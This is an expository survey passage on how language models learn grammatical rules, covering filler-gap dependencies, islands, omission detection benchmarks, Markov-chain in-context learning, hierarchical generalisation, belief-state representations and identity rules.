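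Testing one template is not enough. In the nested sentences, three extra words reduced agreement performance from near-perfect to below chance. Testing several sentence structures, with different distances and attractors, makes it less likely that a result reflects a quirk of one construction and also shows how far the rule extends.

Finally, researchers need access to the probabilities of particular tokens. Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether it understands the question, since a model that had never seen the word *grammatical* could follow the rules but fail to answer. Leivada and colleagues point out that people answer such questions well, so a model's failure is a real difference between its behaviour and theirs. The failure is still not a clean measure of whether the model has learned agreement. If a service returns only text, a researcher can estimate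 probabilities by generating many continuations. With probabilities of 0.06 for *are* and 0.02 for *is*, a thousand continuations would contain about 60 and 20 of them. That is enough to detect the preference in one sentence, but testing thousands of sentences this way would take millions of continuations.

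## Omission tests in token sequences

A listener can notice a missing sound because silence takes up time. A language model receives no timing information and makes one prediction after each token, so deleting a token leaves no gap in its input, and the next token appears one position early.

Suppose a text joins five-token strings that each end by repeating their first token, as in X a b c X Y d e f Y, and a researcher deletes the second X. The model then reads X a b c Y, just as it would if the researcher had replaced the X with a Y. If the next string had also started with X, the deletion would leave X a b c X d e f X. The second string's opening X would pass for the missing ending, and nothing would look wrong until d. Deleting a token therefore never isolates its absence the way a silence does in hearing experiments, because another token always takes its place.

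### Three ways to leave something out

Researchers can leave an object out of "The lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise" in three ways.

| Version | What the model reads | What researchers measure | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | The lion devoured at sunrise | surprisal of *at* | *at* may be unlikely for other reasons |
| Explicit blank | The lion devoured ____ at sunrise | what the model puts in the blank, or predicts after it | the blank gives away that something is missing |
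| Premature end | The lion devoured. | surprisal of the full stop | full stops are more common after some words than others |

The blank and the full stop are tokens with their own frequencies in the training text. All three versions therefore need a comparison sentence in which the same token follows the same words but the omission is acceptable.

Omissions can test whether a language model has learned where a rule allows something to be missing. Researchers don't need them to show that the model predicts, because they can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token after "The lion devoured". Researchers who study hearing use silence to test for prediction because they can't read a listener's expectations directly.

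### Fillers and gaps

In "What did she buy yesterday?", the object of *buy* is missing from its usual place after the verb. Linguists call the empty place a gap and *what* its filler. A sentence with only one of the two is ungrammatical, as in "She bought yesterday", which has no filler, and "What did she buy a coat yesterday?", which has no gap.

Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested this with sets of four sentences, covering every combination of filler or no filler and gap or no gap. In "I know what/that the lion devoured (a gazelle) at sunrise", "what" is the filler, and leaving out "a gazelle" creates the gap. The surprisals below are invented to show the calculation.

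| | With filler (*what*) | Without filler (*that*) | Effect of the filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gap (*devoured a gazelle*) | 6 bits | 4 bits | +2 bits |
| Gap (*devoured at sunrise*) | 5 bits | 9 bits | −4 bits |

The measure is called the licensing interaction:

[S(+filler, −gap) − S(−filler, −gap)] − [S(+filler, +gap) − S(−filler, +gap)]

Here the result is (6 − 4) − (5 − 9) = 6 bits. If *what* made every continuation 1 bit more surprising, both numbers in the first column would rise by 1 and the result would still be 6. If gaps are rare in general, both numbers in the second row rise, which also leaves the result unchanged. When all four surprisals belong to the first word after the verb, the result also gives the change in odds. The gap is twice as likely as the object after *what* (5 bits against 6), but the object is 32 times as likely as the gap after *that* (4 bits against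 9). The filler therefore multiplies the odds of a gap by 64, or 2⁶.

The licensing interaction can hide a failure because it combines two effects into one number. If the filler's effects were −1 and −7 bits instead of +2 and −4, the interaction would still be 6, but the filler would make an object less surprising when it should make it more surprising. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, therefore reported the two effects separately, measuring the first on the object itself and the second on the words after the gap.

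### What the early networks learned

The 2018 study tested two LSTMs trained only to predict text, a large one on a billion-word corpus and a small one on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. Both showed licensing for gaps in subject, object and prepositional object positions. Adding up to 12 words between filler and gap did not consistently weaken licensing. A 5-gram model, used for comparison, scored exactly zero on these tests. When the filler is outside its window, such a model gives the same surprisal with *what* as with *that*, so both differences are zero.

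This rules out counts of neighbouring words but not gapped counts, because *devoured at* may be more common some distance after *what* than after *that*. Wilcox and colleagues also found that licensing fell when the sentence already had a gap, as in "I know what devoured at sunrise", where *what* is already the subject of *devoured*. A gapped count that ignores everything between *what* and the verb would not predict this. But *what* is right next to *devoured* in this sentence, so counts of neighbouring words could explain the fall.

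Islands, which the linguist John Ross described in 1967, are a harder test. They are positions where a gap is unacceptable even with a filler. If a model has fully learned an island, the filler should make no difference there and licensing should be zero. Wilcox and colleagues required only a significant reduction in licensing compared with a similar sentence that allows the gap.

| Where the gap is | Example (unacceptable) | Large LSTM | Small LSTM |
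| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Whether* clause | I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured at the party | reduced | reduced, but not significantly compared with a *that* clause |
| Adverbial clause | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the wrong shelf | reduced | reduced |
| Relative clause | I know who the family bought the painting that depicted last year | reduced in three of four comparisons | reduced in all four |
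| Phrase inside a subject | I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction | not reduced | reduced, but also inside objects, where the gap is allowed |

A reduction could also mean that the network loses track of the filler in complicated sentences. Chowdhury and Zamparelli had earlier attributed similar effects to complexity and word order. Wilcox and colleagues replied that a *whether* clause is no more complex than a *that* clause. Comparing the two is a good control, but it is also the one on which the small network's reduction was not statistically significant.

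The 2019 study added a better control. An island blocks only the gaps inside it. In "I know who the guest that met the count insulted yesterday", the gap after *insulted* is acceptable because the relative clause has already ended. A network that had forgotten the filler would not predict a gap there, whereas one that had learned the island constraint would. The networks' prediction of a gap recovered only partly. It was much weaker than in sentences without an island, and robust in only one model. Forgetting may therefore still explain part of the island effect.

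### Islands in newer models

More recent studies use transformers. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) tested 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters on a syntactic island whose violations people accept to varying degrees. Most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but not "I know what she hates art and loves", although both have a gap in only one of two verb phrases joined by *and*. Across 33 such phrases, the correlation between the licensing interaction and human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across models.

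Neither a rule banning all gaps of this kind nor a rule allowing them all would produce such graded judgements. But knowledge of particular words could produce them. The acceptable phrases tend to begin with verbs that take no object, such as *looked down*. Boguraev and Mahowald trained a simple classifier on standard numerical descriptions of word meaning, using eight clearly acceptable and eight clearly unacceptable phrases. Given only the first verb phrase of each, it correctly classified every phrase left out of its training. The models may have learned something about structure, but the correlation with human ratings could arise without it.

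*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reviews evidence on whether grammar can be learned from text without built-in knowledge of language. It reports that models trained on large corpora capture many islands but have failed on known exceptions, such as sentences where a second gap makes a gap inside an island acceptable. It also cites a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words did not acquire *whether*-type and adverbial islands. The small LSTM of 2018 was trained on a similar amount of text and passed the adverbial test. Chang and colleagues used stricter criteria, which may explain the different results more than any difference in what the networks learned.

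### One rule or several

English has several other constructions with fillers and gaps. If a model has one abstract rule for all of them, training on one should help it with the others. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* by retraining the small LSTM on its original Wikipedia text plus 864 sentences of a single construction, half with a gap. One version was trained on clefts and another on topicalization, which moves the object to the front of the sentence. The numbers are estimates of the licensing interaction with the sign reversed, so a more negative value means stronger licensing.

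| Construction | Original | Added clefts | Added topicalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded question: *I know what Mary bought today* | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| Cleft: *It is these snacks that Mary bought today* | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
| "Tough" sentence: *These snacks are tough to buy here* | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| Topicalization: *These snacks, Mary bought today* | +0.20 | +0.80 | −0.12 (not significant) |

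The added clefts did not teach the network topicalization. Even the added topicalization sentences taught it only that a gap needs a filler, not that a filler needs a gap. "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" was still less surprising to the network than "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week". A combined measure also hid a failure in the original network, which passed the combined test for islands in clefts even though an object in those sentences was more surprising to it without a filler than with one.

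Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately. The evidence for this is limited, because the original network already handled three of the four constructions and only topicalization left clear room for improvement. The extra training also added only 864 sentences to about 3 million, although this was enough to change some results. After training on clefts, the network did better on islands in clefts but lost its sensitivity to islands in "tough" sentences, which a shared rule would not predict.

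Studies of the activity inside larger networks suggest the opposite. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used pairs such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The first can end with a full stop, while the second needs an object such as *him*. They copied one component of the network's activity from the first sentence into the second and checked whether the prediction shifted from *him* to the full stop. They used a training procedure to find the component that produced the largest shift, then tested whether a component learned from some constructions also worked in one left out of training.

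It did, across seven constructions in a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters. The effect was much smaller in control sentences, including pairs such as "the man ran" and "the man liked". These involve the same choice between a full stop and *him* but have no filler, so the component can't just favour full stops. But sharing was incomplete. The effect was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, which shouldn't matter to the rule, and it transferred poorly from one-clause to two-clause sentences.

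These findings are compatible with the retraining results, since a large transformer trained on much more text may share structure that a small LSTM does not. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, examined how much text this takes. They applied the same method to a small transformer at successive points in its training on 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 12. The corpus included speech to children, subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

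The effect is the logarithm of the factor by which the copied component multiplies the odds of the continuation that fits a gap. For questions, it rose from 0.8 after one million words to about 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the last two mean the odds were multiplied by about 20 and 40,000. At 100 million words, components also transferred between constructions, with an effect of 7.8 from topicalization to questions and 6.2 from questions to topicalization. Both were weaker than the effects within questions (10.6) and within topicalization (9.8).

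Children are sensitive to these dependencies at around 18 months, when they have heard far less language. Desai and Nair conclude that children need biases specific to language as well as general statistical learning. But no one can measure this effect in a child, so it is hard to say whether an effect of 3 is smaller than a toddler's. The test also relied on full stops and question marks as signs of a gap, which they acknowledge is a possible confound. They did not test islands, or whether the network recognises when there is no dependency. The results are therefore evidence that a partly shared mechanism develops on this amount of text, but they do not show that the network has learned where the rule stops applying.

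### Naming what someone removed

AbsenceBench asks models to list what is missing from a text instead of measuring their predictions. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed. The 4,302 tasks used poems, lists of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The two texts together averaged about 5,000 tokens.

The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of missing items that a model names with the share of its answers that are correct. A model that copied out an entire poem would name every missing line, but only a tenth of its answers would be correct, so it would score about 18. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, scored 4.9 on poems. The table shows the two best results, both from models in "thinking" mode, and the results of three models that Fu and colleagues also tested with a placeholder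 reading "missing line" at each gap. All the scores date from June 2025.

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, thinking | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with placeholders | 83.3 | 87.4 | 97.7 | 64.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 40.2 | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 |
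| Llama-4-Maverick, with placeholders | 62.1 | 60.7 | 78.9 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with placeholders | 52.1 | 50.4 | 59.2 | 46.8 |

The same three models were far better at finding added lines, with scores of about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. But the added lines came from *Harry Potter*, so a model could pick them out by their style or subject without comparing the two texts. Adding lines from another poem by the same poet would make the comparison fairer.

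Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the way attention finds earlier tokens. Each token supplies a "key", and the network retrieves information from the tokens whose keys match its query. A deleted line supplies no keys in the edited copy, so there is nothing there to retrieve. Adding placeholders, which do supply keys, raised the three averages by 16 to 22 points.

The improvement fits this explanation, but we would expect it even if the explanation were wrong. Placeholders show how many gaps there are and where, so the model only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy the line after it. The same help would benefit a person checking a long poem. The absence of keys for deleted items also doesn't explain why the best model scored 95.4 on numbers and 30.9 on code, since it applies to both.

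Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least for poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that long runs of missing lines are easier because a model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that is still in the edited text. The scoring may also contribute, because a model that copies out the whole original gets about 18 points when a tenth of the lines are missing but 67 when half are.

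These scores are too old to show how well current systems perform. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed Gemini-2.5-flash first with a score of 71.2, and there appear to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026. Two related papers from August 2026 suggest that omissions are still harder to detect than errors. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters checked lists of acceptable answers and caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The ratio was only 1.4 to 1.5 for a frontier model, but the paper attributes this to the model adding entries more readily, not to it being better at finding the missing ones.

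*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined models that check clinical notes. A panel reviewed the problems the models flagged and confirmed 32.2 per cent of the reported wrong doses, compared with 6.1 per cent of the reported omissions. The paper adopts the attention explanation from AbsenceBench, so it does not independently support that explanation. It also notes that placeholders would not solve the problem in practice, because inserting them requires already knowing where the gaps are.

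### Comparing texts and expecting an item

AbsenceBench includes the original text in the prompt, so a model can solve the task by matching lines. Some of the lists contain numbers in random order, where no rule could identify a missing number but a comparison with the original can. A high score therefore does not show that a model has learned a rule, nor does a low score show that it lacks expectations. A filler–gap test provides no original, so the model must already have learned how the rest of the sentence determines whether a missing object is acceptable.

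When a model fails to name a line missing from a copy of a text, researchers could measure surprisal to test whether the model had expected that line. After reading the original, the model should predict each line of the copy from the line before, so surprisal should jump at the line after the gap. If it does, the omission affected the model's predictions even though the model didn't name the missing line. This would still not be evidence of an abstract rule, because the expectation would come from particular lines in the prompt.

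The ordered lists could provide such evidence if researchers withheld the original. One list is 117, 121, 125, 129, 133, and the edited copy leaves out 121. A model that sees only the edited copy has no original to compare it with, so it must infer that the numbers rise by four. If the lists used larger numbers and less familiar steps, the model would also be unlikely to have seen them in training.

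## Models trained from scratch on sequences with known structure

Researchers who generate the training sequences themselves and train a new network on them know how often each pattern occurs without searching a corpus. They can withhold exactly the cases where a rule and a statistic conflict, such as the strings that open with Z in the earlier example. They can also change one property of the data, train again and see whether the network learns a different solution.

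The networks in this work are small and the sequences are artificial, so the results show what next-token training can produce and under which conditions, but not what any particular chatbot has learned.

### Counting transitions or recalling them

In a Markov chain, the probability of each token depends only on the token before it, so a table of transition probabilities describes the chain completely. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, drew a fixed number of such tables at random, all for the same ten tokens, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences from them. Each sequence came from one chain, with no label identifying it. A network could use counts from the prompt, or it could identify which training chain produced the prompt and use that chain's table, stored in its weights. Either approach could rely on token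 frequencies or on transitions, which gives four possible strategies.

An invented example with two tokens, A and B, distinguishes them. Suppose there are two training chains, one in which the letter changes 90 per cent of the time and one in which it repeats 90 per cent of the time. The prompt is A B A B A.

| Strategy | Evidence in the prompt | Probability that B comes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
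| Count items | three As and two Bs | 0.40 |
| Count transitions | B came after A both times | 1.00 |
| Identify the chain from item frequencies | none, because both chains use A and B equally often | 0.50 |
| Identify the chain from transitions | four changes out of four, so almost certainly the first chain | 0.90 |

In a third chain, absent from training, B always follows A, but the two letters are equally likely after B. The letter changes in two thirds of this chain's transitions, so a network that identifies chains from transitions would classify it as the first chain and give A a probability of 0.9 after every B. A network that counts transitions would approach the correct value of 0.5. But recall does better on the training chains, because recognising a known table takes fewer tokens than estimating a new one.

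Gibson and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with ideal versions of the four strategies throughout training. Almost all networks began by counting items, and their later behavior depended on how many chains the training set contained.

| Training chains | After counting items, the network … | New chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 94 | identifies chains, first from item frequencies and gradually from transitions | fails |
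| About 94 to 7,000 | abruptly starts counting transitions, then later switches to identifying chains | succeeds for a while, then fails |
| More than about 7,000 | abruptly starts counting transitions and continues to do so | succeeds |

The lower threshold depends on whether the network starts counting transitions before it memorises the chains. The time it needs to start counting transitions hardly depends on the number of chains, but memorising takes longer when there are more of them. Slowing the growth of the transition-counting mechanism roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it tenfold. Among 64 networks with different random starting points, all trained on 94 chains, some began counting transitions early and others never did.

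The upper threshold of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long networks took to stop relying on transition counts, and a second method gave about 5,000. This threshold appears to depend on the network's capacity. In a simplified network, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the tables cut the threshold by a factor of ten. Both thresholds are therefore specific to this architecture and task, and are weak evidence of how much variety a large language model needs.

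The networks that recalled chains averaged information about neighbouring pairs over the whole prompt into one vector, which later layers used to select a transition table. Gibson and colleagues tested this by activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. When they copied in the vector from a sequence of chain B, a network reading chain A made predictions from B's table. This is direct evidence that the network uses the vector, but it doesn't show that the network memorised its training chains, because the stripped-down network could handle new chains the same way if the vector was large enough and the training chains were diverse.

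The study also addresses what moves a network off the plateau where it predicts like a shorter n-gram model, which Varre and colleagues left open. In a random chain over ten tokens, the next token matches the one before the current token about 10.8 per cent of the time, averaged over the current token, instead of 10 per cent. Training therefore slightly favours attention to the previous token in the first layer, even before later layers can use the result to count transitions. When the researchers removed this regularity from the data, attention to the previous token grew much more slowly at first, as their theory predicted.

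A network that counts transitions in the prompt has learned a general procedure, since it works for transition tables it wasn't trained on. But the procedure computes a local statistic and needs examples in the prompt. The new chains also used the same ten tokens as the old ones, so the experiment distinguishes recall from generalisation to new tables, but doesn't test whether the procedure works for an eleventh token.

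### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Training data can also be compatible with two different rules. A linear rule for forming questions moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. A hierarchical rule, which depends on how the words group into phrases, moves the main verb's auxiliary instead. Both rules turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" But given "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

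In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 50,000 sentence pairs that fit both rules and another 50,000 in which the network only had to copy a statement. Some of the copied statements were like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, but the network was never trained to turn these into questions. It had to do so in the test, and the researchers checked the first word of each question. A network scores 0 per cent if it follows the linear rule and 100 per cent if it follows the hierarchical rule.

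Across this task and four similar ones, transformers trained to predict every token generalised hierarchically more consistently than those trained in four other ways, such as choosing the right auxiliary from a list. They averaged only about 76 per cent on English questions and on changing past tense to present, although some runs reached 100. The next best method presented the statement in the same way but trained the model only on its errors in predicting the output. Models with 12 layers trained this way averaged 60 per cent on English questions, and three of the five runs were perfect.

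One possible reason is that the copied statements contain evidence about structure. Even when a clause separates the subject from the main auxiliary, the two agree. A network trained to predict the statement itself can reduce its loss by learning this agreement, whereas a network trained only to produce the output can copy the auxiliary. If so, the advantage comes partly from additional evidence in the same text and not only from a preference for hierarchy.

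A trained network can contain both the hierarchical and the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that scored 30 per cent on the test questions partway through training and searched for sets of attention heads to switch off. Switching off one set left a subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and scored 100 per cent, while a different set left one that followed the linear rule, scoring 0 but still answering the ambiguous questions correctly. Both subnetworks persisted as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. The researchers found neither when they ran the same search on untrained networks. When they added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the linear subnetwork disappeared.

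To explain the preference for hierarchy, the researchers asked which kind of grammar best describes the training data. They used a simpler task, in which the verb agrees either with its subject or with the nearest noun, and reduced sentences to types such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". By Bayes' rule, a grammar's probability given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. The prior is higher for simpler grammars. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the grammar whose sum is closest to zero is the most probable.

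| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any category may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one but needs many more rules, so the hierarchical grammar scores better overall. With 12 types, a grammar without agreement scores best. Transformers trained on the 120 types chose the verb that the hierarchical rule requires nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for those trained on the 12 types.

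Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation across two training sets. The sets also differ in diversity, which could help for reasons unrelated to which grammar wins. The match on the small set is loose, because a network that followed the winning grammar would ignore agreement even in the sentence types it had trained on. The researchers do not claim that the networks contain such grammars.

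"Move the first auxiliary" is itself an abstract rule, since it applies to any auxiliary in any sentence. So the experiment is good evidence about which of two rules a network prefers, but weaker evidence that the network goes beyond statistics over particular words, because the test sentences use the same vocabulary as the training sentences.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

To predict a structured sequence, a reader often has to track something that no single token reveals, such as whether a clause has ended. A hidden Markov model represents this as a generator that moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. The reader's belief state, η, is the list of probabilities that the reader gives to the hidden states. After token x, the optimal new belief is

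η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the generator, starting in one state, emits x and moves to another. The 1 is a column of ones that adds up the results, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a generator emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or (0 if the bits match, 1 if they differ), and repeats this with new random bits. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle sees a 0.

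| Hidden state before the token | Belief | Chance of emitting 0 | Hidden state after a 0 | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About to draw the first bit | 1/3 | 1/2 | First bit was 0 | 1/3 |
| First bit was 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | Exclusive-or will be 0 | 1/6 |
| First bit was 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | Exclusive-or will be 1 | 1/6 |
| Exclusive-or will be 0 | 1/6 | 1 | About to draw the first bit | 1/3 |
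| Exclusive-or will be 1 | 1/6 | 0 | (impossible) | 0 |

Multiplying the second and third columns gives 1/6, 1/12, 1/12, 1/6 and 0. These add up to 1/2, the probability of reading a 0, and dividing each product by 1/2 gives the last column. If the reader had read a 1, the first row would lead to "first bit was 1", and the products in the last two rows would swap.

In both cases, 0 and 1 are equally likely as the next token, but the probabilities of the next two tokens together differ. After a 0, the next two tokens are 00 or 11 with a probability of 1/3 each and 01 or 10 with a probability of 1/6 each. After a 1, these probabilities are reversed. If the reader also knows that the token opened a group of three, only 00 and 11 can follow a 0, and only 01 and 10 can follow a 1. Keeping the two beliefs separate doesn't help a network trained on next-token prediction to predict the next token,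 but the network will need the distinction to predict the token after that.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on this process, which has 36 distinct belief states. Using linear regression, they could recover the correct beliefs from the activity of all the network's layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token distributions accounted for 31 per cent. The network therefore represented histories differently even when they led to the same next-token prediction.

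The optimal beliefs for a second process, which has three hidden states, form a fractal when plotted. Shai and colleagues used regression to recover this fractal from the last layer of a transformer trained on sequences from the process. The pattern became clearer during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and applied it to the rest, and it vanished when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. These checks make it unlikely that the regression created the pattern.

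But researchers can read a belief from the activity with a regression even if later layers don't read it. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require such a representation. Researchers could test whether the network uses the beliefs by replacing the part of the activity that encodes one belief with the part that encodes another. If it does, then in the exclusive-or process, swapping "first bit was 0" for "first bit was 1" should leave the next prediction unchanged and reverse the one after it.

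*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how a one-layer transformer computes beliefs about the hidden state of the three-state process. The optimal update processes tokens in order, but attention combines all earlier tokens at once. The researchers therefore derived the best update that attention can make by summing a separate correction for each token, equal to what that token alone would imply about the current hidden state. If the generator moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, a token's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3*x* at every step. With *x* = 0.15, this factor is 0.55, so the influence falls to 0.30 after two steps and 0.17 after three.

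The attention weights in the trained network followed this decay closely. The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when *x* exceeds 1/3, because the factor is then negative and attention weights cannot be. Networks with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely, and adding a second head fixed this. After attention, the network's feedforward layer reshaped the approximate beliefs into nearly optimal ones.

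This is better evidence than decoding alone that the network computes beliefs, because the theory predicted the weights and the effect of adding a head. But it covers only one family of processes. In the exclusive-or process, no single earlier token helps predict the next one, so adding up separate corrections would leave the prediction at 1/2, and a network has to combine tokens in some other way.

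The vocabularies had two or three tokens, and the researchers could run every possible input through the networks. The networks had probably seen most or all of those inputs in training. The beliefs capture structure that next-token counts don't, but nobody tested whether they would carry over to new symbols.

### Broad classes before particular words

Two studies from 2026 found that networks learn about classes before particular items, the opposite of what would be expected if they learned rules by first storing examples and then generalising. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small through training on web text, which gives them less control than an artificial corpus but tests the question on real language. They compared verbs that take a recipient, such as *give*, with verbs of motion, such as *go*. Both can come before *to the*, but *family* is a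 likely next word for the first class and *airport* for the second.

For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word predictions over many sentences and measured how much the averages differed. The recipient and motion classes separated 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ from one another. For two other classes, with verbs such as *speak* and *spray*, differences between the classes and within them appeared at the same time. In a comparison based on counts from the same corpus, individual verbs diverged first, and the recipient and motion classes separated later.

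The 50-step lead is weak evidence by itself because Jian and Manning detected classes with a significance test over dozens of verbs, which can pick up small but consistent differences before the average difference within a class visibly rises. Their firmer finding is that verb-specific differences never came first and kept growing until the end of training.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, used an artificial grammar in which every string contains tokens from four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each category has 40 tokens. Q is divided into halves and quarters, and the preceding tokens determine which quarter can occur. They trained 100 transformers on 95 per cent of the possible strings. The models first learned to predict a Q token, then one from the correct half, and finally one from the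 correct quarter. At one early stage, a model's 40 most probable continuations of a context were all Q tokens, but some that never followed that context in training ranked above some that did.

The order makes sense given how much each distinction reduces the loss. The researchers also added a fifth category of 10 tokens, one of which stands at the start or the end of every string, bringing the vocabulary to 170 tokens. A uniform guess gives a loss of 7.4 bits. Knowing the broad category reduces this to 5.3 bits, knowing the half to 4.3 and knowing the quarter to 3.3. The broadest distinction brings the largest gain, and every string provides evidence for it. The models were also tiny, with one layer, one attention head and four numbers to represent each token, which may have favoured coarse categories.

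These findings are compatible with the n-gram phases described earlier, in which models first resemble word frequencies, then bigrams and then longer n-grams. Wang and colleagues use "global" for patterns that cover a broad category, not a long distance, and both their broad and narrow patterns fit within a few tokens. The n-gram studies measure how much context a model's predictions reflect, while the class studies measure how finely the model distinguishes the items in that context. A model can improve on both, and its early predictions can be both short-range and coarse.

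A model's predictions can closely match item counts even if it has learned only class averages. Suppose that, in the corpus, the probability of *airport* is 0.30 after *went*, 0.20 after *walked*, 0.02 after *gave* and 0.04 after *sold*. Such a model would predict 0.25 for both motion verbs and 0.03 for the other two, and its predictions would correlate with the corpus probabilities at 0.95. A high correlation with bigram counts early in training is therefore compatible with class-level learning. To find out whether item counts or class averages describe the model better, researchers would have to compare each saved version's predictions with both.

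Some results fit both orders of learning. GPT-2 distinguished verbs with and without an object within 100 training steps, learned verb classes after 100, and learned relative clauses, which involve longer distances, after 1,000. Jian and Manning caution that the frequency of these constructions might explain the sequence. The networks trained on between 94 and 7,000 Markov chains show both orders in data where the researchers knew all the counts. These networks moved from item frequencies to transitions, and then from a procedure that works for any chain to the transition tables of particular chains.

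### How much the local context leaves open

Someya and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, tested how the structure of a language affects how well networks learn it. They trained LSTMs and transformers on artificial languages and on altered versions of natural text, and measured each language's m-local entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next token given only the preceding m − 1 tokens. Both kinds of network learned a language less well when its m-local entropy was higher.

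Two languages can be equally unpredictable overall but differ on this measure. In the exclusive-or process, a reader who knows the rule and the position still faces two random bits in every three tokens, or 0.67 bits per token. The same is true of a copying language, in which the third token repeats the second. But with one preceding token in view (m = 2), the copying language has an entropy of 0.92 bits, because adjacent tokens match two thirds of the time, while the exclusive-or language has the maximum of 1 bit. With two preceding tokens, the exclusive-or language still has 0.92 bits. Given the finding of Someya and colleagues, networks should learn the copying language more easily.

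This preference for informative neighbours makes a network's failure on a long-range rule harder to interpret, because the network may have needed more training or more data. Networks can still learn such rules despite the preference. The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained learned enough of the exclusive-or process for them to decode its beliefs, although the transition counts in that process contain no information.

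## Identity rules and the internal mechanisms that apply them

An identity rule, such as ABA or ABB, specifies which positions hold the same item, whatever the items are. Researchers can therefore test it with items that have no relevant counts, which the experiments on Markov chains and hidden states did not do. Psychologists first ran this test on infants, which started a dispute about how to tell whether a neural network has learned a rule.

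### Familiar patterns in new syllables

In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played two minutes of synthetic speech to 16 seven-month-old infants. One group heard ABA strings such as *ga ti ga*, and the other heard ABB strings such as *ga ti ti*. Both groups then heard strings of new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Infants looked towards the sound for an average of 9.0 seconds when a string broke the pattern they had heard and 6.3 seconds when it followed the pattern. Fifteen of the 16 looked longer when a string broke the pattern.

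Transition counts can't explain the difference. Neither *wo* nor *fe* occurred in the first phase, so every transition in both test strings has a count of zero, and backing off to single-syllable counts also gives zero.

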